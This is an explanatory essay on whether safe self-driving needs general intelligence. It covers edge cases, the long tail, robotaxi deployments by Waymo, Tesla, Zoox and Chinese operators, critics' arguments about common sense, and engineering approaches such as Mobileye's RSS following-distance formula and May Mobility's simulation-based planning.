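# Does safe self-driving require general intelligence?

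## Driverless cars, the long tail and the meanings of general intelligence

A self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate for a whole trip with nobody at the wheel. The hardware and software that do this make up its automated driving system, or ADS. Companies in the United States and China already sell rides in such cars, commonly called robotaxis, and the cars cope well in ordinary traffic. The dispute is about whether they can also handle unusual situations safely without something like a person's general understanding of the world.

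*Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A driver is waiting at a junction when a pickup truck carrying traffic cones crosses ahead. A person sees that the cones are cargo, but cones normally indicate roadworks, so a driving program that reacts to them may brake for roadworks that don't exist. Its developers can write an exception for cones on trucks, or collect more pictures of them. But the exception gives the wrong answer when the truck has stopped and some of the cones are standing on the road around it. A person gets both scenes right by knowing that people carry cones on trucks and put them on the ground to close off a road. Fu and colleagues did not test the scene on any commercial robotaxi, so it only illustrates the difficulty.

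Engineers call a scene like this an edge case, a rare situation that nobody specifically built or trained the system to handle. One edge case hardly matters, but the number of kinds does. If there were a thousand kinds and a car met each of them once in a million miles, it would meet one every thousand miles, which for a busy taxi might be once a week. This is called the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations by how common they are, with a few tall bars on the left and then a very long run of tiny ones. Large fleets meet these rare situations often. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, the Alphabet company with the biggest American service, drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a once-in-a-million-miles scene comes up about 33 times in three months in California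 alone.

### How a conventional system drives

Most driving systems have split the job into stages, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual ones. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and identifies the surface the car could drive on. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path among them, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many systems also match sensor data against a detailed stored map. The split is attractive because engineers can test, repair or replace one stage without redoing the rest.

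Driverless cars are weakest somewhere between perception and planning. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two photographs of roads where perception finds much the same free space ahead. One shows a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, and the car may use the space. The other shows a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons have ended. Children may run out between the parked cars, so driving at the speed limit may be too fast, depending on whether it is a school day or a holiday. None of this is in the list of objects that perception produces. Ullrich and colleagues judged in January 2026 that human drivers were still better at putting such details together.

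The main alternative is end-to-end driving, in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into a driving path. Tesla moved to it in 2024. The two reviews disagree about how far the industry has followed. Nebot and Berrio Perez see a decisive change by 2024–25, while Ullrich and colleagues still describe the modular design as predominant. The disagreement is partly about labels, since developers have been putting learned components inside the modules for years.

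### Levels, limits and stopping

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels by what it leaves for the human to do. At Level 0 the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, but with either, the human has to watch the road throughout. The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that private owners use, sold as "Supervised", is Level 2 even if the car completes a whole trip without a correction. A Level 3 system drives by itself under set conditions, such as a motorway jam, but can require the human to take over. A Level 4 system also works only under set conditions, but doesn't need a human ready to take over. A Level 5 system wouldn't need one either, and would work anywhere a human could drive. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4, and nobody sells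 a Level 5 car.

The levels describe how driving is divided between human and car, not how well the car drives. A Level 4 car may drive well or badly, and its set conditions might cover one car park or most of a state. Those conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the places, roads, speeds, weather and times for which its makers designed the system. Amazon's Zoox, for example, has a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. The federal road safety regulator has barred it from roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour and from heavy rain, snow and thick leaves, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A domain can also shrink. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, as Hubbard notes, and after returning them, it paused driverless freeway rides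 again in November.

When a Level 4 car reaches the edge of its operating domain, loses a sensor or cannot find a way forward, it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop at the kerb if possible and in the lane if not. A person elsewhere may then send advice or permission to carry on (remote assistance). Developers can therefore have the car stop when it cannot handle a situation, an option that human drivers also have but seldom use. Stopping one car on a quiet street causes a delay of a few minutes, but stopping on a fast road or in front of a fire engine can be dangerous.

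### From the desert races to paid rides

The modern field dates from three contests run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In 2004 it offered a prize for crossing a desert course of about 140 miles without a driver, and no vehicle got farther than eight miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's won. The 2007 Urban Challenge took place on a former air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars, and Carnegie Mellon University won. Google hired people from these teams for the self-driving project it started in 2009, which became Waymo in 2016.

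Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, began driverless commercial service in Wuhan in August 2022. Robotaxi services spread slowly to new cities at first. In Los Angeles, Waymo launched in October 2023, got state approval for paid driverless rides in March 2024 and opened to the general public that November (Hall 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). Waymo started in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, and Tesla followed in June, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

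By late 2026 Waymo was well ahead in the United States. In September it reached 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), or 13 metropolitan areas according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). In October it began adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas where it already operated (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California requires operators to file ride counts, so the most reliable figure available is Hubbard's for that state, about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) put the total for all Waymo's cities at more than half a million rides a week.

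By November, Tesla had service with no staff in the car in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a tracker, based partly on crowd-sourced sightings, that put Tesla's fleet above 1,300 vehicles. Tesla did not say how many of the ten million miles it drove with an employee aboard. A large share was probably supervised, because its count of miles without an employee had only just passed one million in early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

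Zoox is much smaller, with about 100 cars in August. It had given nearly a million free rides before it began charging in Las Vegas that month, according to The Next Web's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*. Hall reports that it also had an early-rider programme in San Francisco and carried only employees, their families and friends in Santa Monica. CBS News describes the same arrangement in Atlanta in *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*.

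City counts for the Chinese companies combine different stages of operation. Apollo Go's 30 cities range from places where it is only testing to places where it sells driverless rides, as the business site 虎嗅网 points out in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). In Wuhan, its showcase city, many cars stopped abnormally at the end of March 2026 and commercial service ceased across the city. In November the company was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return. Baidu does not publish the size of Apollo Go's fleet, but it reports about 34 million automated kilometres worldwide in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*. That is about 21 million miles, well short of what Waymo drove in California alone.

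Pony.ai, based in Guangzhou, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to Pony AI's own filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It serves more than 1,000 square kilometres of Guangzhou, runs driverless cars to Shenzhen's airport, and in September started driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb. The only ride figure found is for its newest cars in Shenzhen, which each averaged 23 orders a day in February. WeRide, also based in Guangzhou, had more than 1,800 vehicles in over 60 cities and 13 countries at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), though that total may include vehicles other than robotaxis. It began driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi in late 2025.

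### Two targets and three meanings

Several companies run driverless cars at scale. Whether that answers the question about general intelligence depends on what the car must be able to do and what the term means.

Safe self-driving could mean that a fleet crashes less often than human drivers do, averaged over all its miles within the limits its operator has set. It could also mean that a car drives competently anywhere a person can, including on unmapped farm tracks and flooded village streets. A car can meet the first standard and fail the second, because an average can hide poor driving in rare situations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that odd scenes fill one mile in a thousand, and that human drivers crash twice per million miles in ordinary traffic and 20 times per million in odd scenes. A robotaxi that crashes 0.5 times per million ordinary miles and 200 times per million odd ones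 crashes ten times as often as people do in the long tail of odd scenes. Overall, it still crashes about a third as often as they do (0.7 against 2.0 per million miles), because nearly all its driving is ordinary.

"General intelligence" is harder to define. In AI research it often means humanlike ability in every field, so that one system could draft a contract, diagnose a rash and drive. Driving within set limits plainly doesn't require that. Robotaxi software does nothing but drive, and if its crash record holds up, that settles the question. The answer is a little less clear for driving anywhere, because drivers may face situations involving so many parts of life that a machine able to handle them all might also be able to do most other things. But plenty of people with quite narrow abilities drive well, which counts against requiring humanlike ability in every field.

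Others mean everyday common sense, which Fu and colleagues define as "sound and practical judgement of what is going on around us". How much of it a car needs depends heavily on where the car must drive. Within set limits, an operator can often substitute caution for understanding. A car that brakes needlessly for a truckload of cones usually does no more than waste a few seconds and risk a bump from behind. But a car that must go anywhere would stop so often that it effectively couldn't drive. Even on familiar streets, caution works only if something in the scene triggers it. A crude system that is too careful around the cone truck is not careful enough on the street outside the school, because it registers only clear road. An engineer can patch that particular scene with a map of schools and their hours, and much of the disagreement is about how many situations such patches can cover.

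The most modest meaning of general intelligence is the ability to generalise, or to act correctly in situations that were not in the training data. Every driving system needs some of this ability, because no two trips through the same junction are identical, but how much it needs depends on the target. A fleet in a mapped city has to generalise to new arrangements of familiar things, while a car that can go anywhere has to handle road layouts, signs and local habits that its developers never recorded. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that large models trained on fleet data generalise better than older designs because their training covers far more situations. If so, a model might handle the cone truck because its training data included thousands of loaded trucks, without understanding what cones are for.

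People switch between these meanings without noticing. Fu and colleagues argue that driving needs common sense, then propose using a large language model partly because they consider such models an early form of artificial general intelligence. A reader could easily conclude that the cone truck example shows a need for artificial general intelligence, when at most it shows a need for common sense.

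## The case that safe driving needs broad understanding

In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane (2004) asked which tasks people would go on doing better than computers. One of their examples was a left turn against oncoming traffic. They wrote that it involves so many factors that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does.

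Levy and Murnane (2005) argued in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, a paper adapted from the book, that a computer can take over a task if it can get the information in a usable form and if somebody can express the processing as rules. They thought a truck driver's left turn met neither condition. The driver uses what he sees and hears from the street and the pavement, and the feel of the brake pedal and the wheel, which is hard to turn into data. He also couldn't state the rules he follows, a problem they summed up with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase: "We can know more than we can tell."

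Levy and Murnane make a separate argument in the same paper that has lasted better, which is that software mostly solves the problems its writers foresaw. They describe a new Ford with a dead power seat. The garage's diagnostic tool checks the switch, the wire and the motor, because engineers foresaw that those could fail. If the real cause is an unexpected interaction between electronic parts, the tool finds nothing wrong and the mechanic has to work out the cause, perhaps by comparing the fault with an earlier one.

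The left-turn example dated quickly. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, quoted the sentence about it and noted that Google had announced several self-driving Toyotas only six years later. Autor, an economist who had worked with Levy and Murnane, explained in 2014 that engineers were getting around Polanyi's problem by building machines that learn from human examples and so pick up rules that people follow but can't state. Levy and Murnane had already counted neural networks as a kind of rule, so their mistake was to underrate what such networks could learn. Unprotected left turns are still hard for both self-driving cars and people, and Waymo trains its cars specially for them, according to Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*.

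Levy and Murnane returned to driving in *Dancing with Robots* (2013) with a different example, a softball that rolls into the street ten feet ahead of a car. A laser system detects a ball three and a half inches across, which is no danger to the car. An experienced driver brakes, because a child may be running after it. The laser system lacks the information that children chase balls, and better steering would not supply it. Levy and Murnane added that Google had made the job easier by giving its car hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and a human driver for emergencies.

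### Edge cases and common sense

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, reprints a 2016 interview in which he made much the same complaint about machine learning. A learned system does well when the road resembles its training data, but the road may not. Google's team had recently taught its cars to recognise leaves. Marcus welcomed this, but said that a person can work out what an unfamiliar object might be and how it got there, without a separate lesson for each object. He gave the example of a parade. Most drivers have seen few parades, yet they see the crowd and decide to stop and wait a while. A car that has learned to recognise pedestrians one at a time might not interpret a crowd correctly. By August 2023 Marcus allowed that snow and rain caused fewer problems than they used to, but he thought edge cases were as much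 of a problem as ever, citing a driverless car that had recently got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco.

In The Next Web's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that safe driving depends on common sense. She imagines a driver who rounds a bend and sees something in the road. The driver will run over a paper bag, steer round broken glass, stop for a dog and carry on towards pigeons, which will fly away. The driver may plough through a heap of snow but go round a snowman. Mitchell thinks people are born with some of the knowledge behind these choices and learn the rest by living in the world. Babies know within about five months that a hidden object still exists, and by 18 months they can tell when somebody needs help. People rarely notice that they have this knowledge, so hardly anyone has written it down and programmers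 can't simply type it in. Mitchell doubts that more training data or more rules would be enough.

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, the engineer Missy Cummings (2021) gives the most detailed account of what self-driving cars lack. She distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensory input, from top-down reasoning, which fills the gaps from experience and expectation. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a human driver sees the exposed pieces and infers where the line runs.

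Cummings then ranks driving tasks by how uncertain they are. Keeping in lane is a skill, and sensors supply nearly all the information it needs. Stopping at a stop sign means choosing the right stored rule. Recognising a stop sign behind branches takes knowledge of what is probably there, and sorting out several contradictory signs takes expert judgement, because no rule covers the situation. She argues that machine learning did well on the easy tasks, and that demonstrations on sunny, well-marked roads looked good because most driving consists of those tasks. In her view, it failed in novel situations because it could not reason about cause and effect.

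Engineers usually answer that they need more pictures of hidden signs. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", since every new sensor or set of conditions requires another large batch of data. Her main real-world example is a driverless shuttle that met a tractor-trailer backing up slowly to get more room. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as another driver would have done, and the two collided. The example is imperfect because the shuttle couldn't reverse at all, so understanding the truck driver's intentions wouldn't have let it back up.

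Elon Musk, who was trying to sell self-driving cars, started from a similar premise. He said in 2021 that roads suit eyes and brains, so a car that drives unsupervised everywhere needs a major part of "real-world AI", according to Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*. In another post that year, quoted in Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Didn't Realize How Hard Self-Driving Would Be*, he wrote that generalised self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI" and that he hadn't expected it to be so hard.

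Musk supports only part of the case. The "large part" he wrote about is less than general intelligence, and he was referring only to "generalized" self-driving, meaning cars that can go more or less anywhere. He also reached the opposite conclusion to Marcus, expecting Tesla to build the missing AI with cameras and neural networks and produce a car far safer than the average driver.

kraemahz (2022), a user of LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, made the boldest version of this case in *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* A problem is AGI-complete if solving it is as hard as building artificial general intelligence. kraemahz accepted that Waymo could operate in constrained cities, but expected trouble without those constraints, when a car has to predict how other people will act towards it and towards one another. People might box it in, throw paint at its cameras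 or dress as road workers to rob it. It might also meet sinkholes, crumbling verges and debris from landslides.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the case out formally, but together they support something like this:

1. The rare situations that a driver can meet are open-ended, and new kinds keep turning up.
2. So no list of rules and no collection of training examples covers them all.
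3. People cope because they understand what causes what and what others are trying to do.
4. A machine without that understanding will therefore keep failing, in ways for which nobody prepared it.

Even if safe driving needs broad understanding, it is "AGI-complete" only if nothing short of general intelligence can provide that understanding. kraemahz asked whether this was true but didn't argue that it was.

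The argument from open-endedness requires new scenes in which the car's usual response is wrong. Differences in detail aren't enough, since no two scenes match in every detail. A mattress, a ladder and a dead deer in the lane pose much the same problem, and a car that avoids any large unknown object can handle all three. Marcus's incidents show that really new problems occur, but not how often, which is an empirical question.

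Good results on ordinary roads don't show that a car can handle rare situations. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017) warns that engineers who deal with the most common cases first, and stop at, say, 99.9 percent, may never reach the rare ones that matter. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, on a faultless ride he took in a Waymo car around 2014. Karpathy thought the product was very close, but Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the public until 2020.

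The claim about training examples is also empirical, although it looks like simple logic. No dataset contains every driving situation, but a model that generalises can handle situations missing from its training data. In 2016 Marcus said the systems were "just memorizing things". This step of the argument holds if that is still true of today's models, and fails if they generalise well.

Mitchell and Cummings largely assume that people cope with strange driving situations by understanding them, and their examples are persuasive. But whether they do is a question for psychologists, and drivers may also rely on habit, slow down and hope for the best, or copy the car in front.

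Whether safe driving needs broad understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means. If it means whatever enables a driver to act sensibly in new situations, the claim is true by definition, because any car that coped would count as understanding, however it worked inside. The claim would then give engineers no guidance about what to build. If "understanding" means a humanlike grasp of causes and purposes, the claim is much stronger and could be false, because a machine might drive safely using caution, maps and a huge number of examples.

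Mitchell clearly intends the humanlike meaning. She discusses a DARPA programme to build software with the knowledge of an 18-month-old, and expects that somebody could train a program to pass the tests without giving it the general intelligence that lets babies pass them. She may well be right, but by the same reasoning, a car could have a fine driving record without common sense.

### Replies

Replying to kraemahz on LessWrong, ChristianKl pointed out that a car only has to make the kind of decisions people make in a few seconds, and doesn't need most of the abilities of a general intelligence. This is a good answer to the claim that driving is "AGI-complete", but a weaker one to Mitchell and Cummings, because a quick decision can depend on years of learning. The driver who brakes for the softball reacts at once, but only because of what they have learned about children from experience.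 Cummings says that top-down reasoning is almost instantaneous. ChristianKl wasn't fully convinced by the argument, and recalled Musk saying that Tesla's software had to become much more general than the company first expected.

Another user, quanticle, doubted that people handle any of the hostile acts on kraemahz's list especially well. A human driver is also stuck when somebody stands in front of the car to cause a delay. It is right to compare self-driving cars with people, since nobody expects human drivers to be perfect. But the reply works mainly because kraemahz chose situations that are hard for everyone. It doesn't apply to parades, snowmen or balls in the street, which people handle with little trouble.

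quanticle wanted designers to have the car do what people really do, even where the written rules differ. ChristianKl had an example from a woman who grew up in Karachi. If the road is quiet and a motorcycle tries to pull up beside a car at a red light, she said, the driver moves off, because the rider may be a mugger. A car could learn that habit from recordings of local drivers without knowing anything about crime.

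Viliam, a third user, expected criminals to invent new tricks, which would be harder for driverless cars to handle. A gang that blocks a road gains little if drivers recognise the attack and keep going, but much more if every driverless car stops. Driverless cars could therefore create situations that appear in no record of human driving.

The most practical reply to this argument is that a car can stop when it doesn't understand a situation. Levy and Murnane described the principle in 2005 with an airport kiosk that directs the passenger to a desk agent when anything unexpected happens. A robotaxi that pulls over and asks for help does much the same. Marcus's own parade example supports this reply. A person would think about the crowd and decide to wait, and a car that stops because it can't interpret the crowd also waits.

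Unlike the kiosk, which always detects an answer that doesn't fit, a car may not notice that anything is wrong. The one in the wet concrete presumably took it for ordinary road. Stopping doesn't always help, either. The shuttle needed to get out of the truck's way. Marcus also mentions ten driverless cars that lost contact with their operations centre in the same month and caused a problem by stalling in a busy street.

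Stopping also doesn't help a car that has to get somewhere. Jalopnik fully accepted Cummings's argument, then suggested that people might settle for Level 4 automation on roads monitored and maintained so that cars rarely need top-down reasoning.

### Rodney Brooks, and who has moved since 2023

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a fully driverless car "does not need to have general human level intelligence". People often count him among those who think safe driving needs broad understanding, understandably, since he argued in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* that odd situations would delay fully driverless cars for a very long time.

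Brooks argued that a machine with human-level intelligence could surely drive, so building one must be at least as hard as building a self-driving car. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, and Brooks inferred that general intelligence was at least as far off. His argument assumes that general intelligence is enough for driving, not that driving requires it. When a reader agreed with him that the lack of AGI was holding the cars back, Brooks replied that he hadn't said that. He was "not so sure" whether Level 5 needs full AGI.

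In 2018, Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028. In the summer of 2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo "appears to have delivered" taxis that drive themselves, and immediately listed the people who help them. He now counts services with remote helpers towards the 50, but still expects his prediction to be right.

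Cummings has kept her position. In her slides, Cummings (2024) uses the same scale from skill to expertise and warns that probabilistic estimates don't amount to judgement under uncertainty. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) still lists AI blind spots among the things designers and testers must allow for.

Marcus hardened his position in late 2023, after news came out of how much remote help the robotaxi company Cruise was using. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, he called driving with that much help semi-autonomy and predicted that within a few years people would probably see the industry as an "epic fail". He also wrote that transformers, the type of network behind language models, would not bring Level 5, because they make things up and handle outliers badly. Given how much Waymo has grown, his forecast about the industry looks wrong so far, but the one about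 Level 5 has not yet been proved wrong.

Marcus has also raised a narrower doubt. A commenter on his newsletter quotes him as writing that Waymo ran in a few extremely well-mapped cities with mostly good weather, and that the generality of its approach was still in question. Waymo now operates in many more cities, but it still chooses and maps them. The company shares his worry about models that make things up. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, raised it in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), but as a reason for putting more than a better model in the car.

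Mitchell's essay and Musk's remarks both date from 2021, so they don't show what either person thinks of the cars now on the road. Musk was right that the problem was harder than he had expected. More than five years later, the software in privately owned Teslas is still Level 2.

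## The case that engineering and restricted operation are enough

On the opposing view, a car can drive safely without understanding every situation, as long as it avoids hitting things, recognises when a situation is beyond it, and drives only where its makers have shown that it works. People associate this position with Waymo, Zoox and Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. None of them has set out the whole case in one place, and part of it comes from a smaller company, May Mobility.

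Supporters argue that a machine without understanding won't necessarily fail dangerously, even if rare situations never run out and people cope with them by understanding them. For example, a car can steer around a snowman without being able to identify it.

### Turning meaning into geometry

Much of what a driver must interpret on a street stays the same from day to day, such as where the lanes run, which traffic light controls which lane and who has to give way. A company can work this out in advance, store it in a detailed map and leave the car to find its position on it. Cummings's examples of a lane marking under patchy snow and a stop sign behind branches then become mostly measurement problems, because the map already contains the line and the sign.

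*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which laid out Mobileye's approach, gives three uses for the company's map. The map shows road beyond the car's view, such as a coming exit, and provides a second source to compare with the cameras. It also stores each lane as a three-dimensional curve, which the car can use to convert a flat camera image into positions on the road. The map becomes outdated when roadworks move the lanes, so Mobileye collects updates from the cameras on ordinary drivers' cars.

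The car relies on its sensors to detect anything that moves or has just appeared. Lidar and radar measure the distance to a solid surface whether or not the software can identify the object. A mattress in the lane registers as a shape with a certain size and distance, which is enough for the car to steer round it or stop. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make the same point in a picture caption in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*: "Knowing the obstacle exists means we can navigate around it."

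Using several kinds of sensor also protects against the failure of one, but how much depends on how engineers combine them. Often the cameras supply some facts and the lidar others, and the software merges them into a single picture of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* instead describes a system in which the cameras produce one complete picture and the radar and lidar produce another. Mobileye develops the two on separate fleets of test cars, so that each can drive a car without the other.

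The 2017 paper illustrates the benefit with a calculation for three sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability p in an hour of driving, and any two miss one together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The vote is wrong only if at least two systems fail at once, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability of a missed danger is at most 3cp². The same limit applies to false alarms, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp². If c is 1 and p is one in 100,000, the voting system makes a dangerous mistake less than once in a billion hours. The company can then test each system for about 100,000 hours instead of testing the combined system for a billion.

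The result depends on c, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue is low but do not measure. Their reasons are decent, because bad weather blinds cameras but not radar, while stray metal confuses radar but not cameras. Independent sensors help much less when they all work correctly. For example, all three could accurately report wet concrete as a flat grey surface without detecting that it was soft.

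Koopman, a leading critic of the self-driving industry who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* where position alone doesn't determine what a car should do. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round, even though the person, pole and sign are in nearly the same places. A map of permanent signs would help, but Koopman points out that maps can be wrong and that some cars lack one.

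### A rule for following distance

Once a car has located the objects around it, it must determine how close is too close. Mobileye's method is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built from five "common sense" rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way rather than take it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. Because engineers supply the common sense, the car only has to do arithmetic to apply the rules.

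For the first rule, they imagine the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as it is likely to. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that moment, before it brakes rather gently. The gap has to be large enough for both to stop without touching:

    d = max(0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

- d is the smallest safe gap, measured from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
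- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the most braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), with ρ at half a second, a at 3 m/s², b_min at 4 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 metres during its response time, plus 0.4 metres because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 21.5 metres per second and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

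Most of that distance comes from assuming that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the gap would fall to 14 metres. If it instead had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the gap would rise to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because the formula can't determine which ones are reasonable.

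When the gap falls below d, the car has its response time to react, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof works from one safe moment to the next to show that the car will never run into the one ahead, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max and that the rear car's brakes deliver b_min. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a separate proof, done with a computer theorem prover, that covers only movement along the lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and prove that there would be no collisions if everyone obeyed them.

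Other drivers do not obey the RSS rules, so RSS can't guarantee that a car will never crash. A car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause a collision. The distances it requires are also hard to keep on a busy road. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes them as intentionally conservative, and other drivers will pull into a 43-metre gap, after which the car has to drop back and open another.

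The proof also assumes that the car has perceived everything that matters. The formula takes the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed as inputs, so it offers no protection from a vehicle that the sensors missed. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) similarly points out that safety rules of this kind can take wider circumstances into account but still depend on uncertain perception.

Hidden people are a harder problem. A car that allowed for a sprinting child behind every parked vehicle could hardly move, so RSS lets engineers cap the speed at which the car must expect an unseen person to emerge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example, and let the car drive as though a child behind a parked car will not dash out in front of it. That is a bad assumption on the street outside the school just after lessons. RSS allows a more cautious assumption for that street at that hour, but an engineer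 has to set it.

### Simulating the next few seconds

May Mobility's driverless vans work out how to respond on the spot. Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues describe the method, multi-policy decision-making, in *MPDM*. The vehicle has a set of behaviours to choose from, such as staying in lane or turning at the junction. It simulates what would happen if it adopted each one, with other road users reacting as the scene unfolds, and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. It repeats this as the scene changes.

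Edwin Olson, the company's chief executive and one of the method's inventors, told the University of Michigan that the simulator on the vehicle runs about 30,000 times faster than real time. If a single simulation runs at that speed, simulating ten seconds of traffic takes a third of a millisecond, and the van can simulate about 3,000 possible futures every second.

Tech Brew (2024) described a demonstration ride using the method in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with a safety driver aboard. Another car had the right of way, but its driver held back, and after a moment the van turned left in front of it. Olson said the van had run thousands of simulations to find the right thing to do. One ride with the chief executive as guide is weak evidence of reliability, but it shows the van departing from the formal right of way in response to another driver's behavior.

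Olson agrees with much of the case for broad understanding. He told Tech Brew in February 2026 that trying to collect every edge case "doesn't work very well", because new situations keep turning up. A 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons handles them by reasoning. Marcus had made much the same point about parades. But Olson thinks a car can do the necessary reasoning with a model of how people behave on and around roads, and that it would need far less data than a car that learns by rote. He is less worried about odd objects, such as a disco ball carried by a pedestrian, and says general-purpose vision software does a pretty good job with them.

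May Mobility's *Autonomy at Scale* also argues against deciding responses in advance, because the same opening scene can develop in several ways and a preprogrammed response may turn out to be wrong. This is a good argument for simulating possible futures, but a simulator can only play out what its model contains. If the model includes a ball rolling into the road but no rule that children follow balls, no child will appear in any of the 3,000 simulated futures. The method should still do well with new arrangements of familiar road users.

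### Stopping when in doubt

Any of these methods can fail in a strange enough scene, so the car also has to detect when it can't handle one. It can measure some of its limits directly. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, the company's cars slow down as fog thickens and do not drive without a human when snow or ice covers much of the road. Waymo designs them to reach a minimal risk condition if they meet anything outside their limits.

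An unfamiliar scene is harder to detect than fog. Koopman pictures training data as points on a chart, with one cluster for dry days and another for wet ones. A damp road after rain falls between the clusters, and a frozen road falls far outside both. In principle, software can estimate how far a new scene lies from its training data and slow the car when the distance is large. Disagreement between two sensing systems is another warning sign.

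A car that detects a problem can wait. Tech Brew (2025) describes a ride in a May Mobility van, with nobody at the wheel, that found a garbage truck blocking its way in a car park. The truck hadn't started emptying the nearby dumpster, and a human driver might have gone round it. The van waited until the truck had finished and moved. Olson conceded that this might not have been perfect, "but it did a safe thing".

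The stop was safe because it happened in a car park and not on a fast road. On a fast road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count even braking hard for something that isn't there as a safety-critical error. Waymo treats stopping as a risk too. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software, including "impeded progress". For each release, the company predicts how much its cars will stop improperly, slow down or strand themselves, and compares these predictions with targets. It looks separately at stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles and the contribution to crashes.

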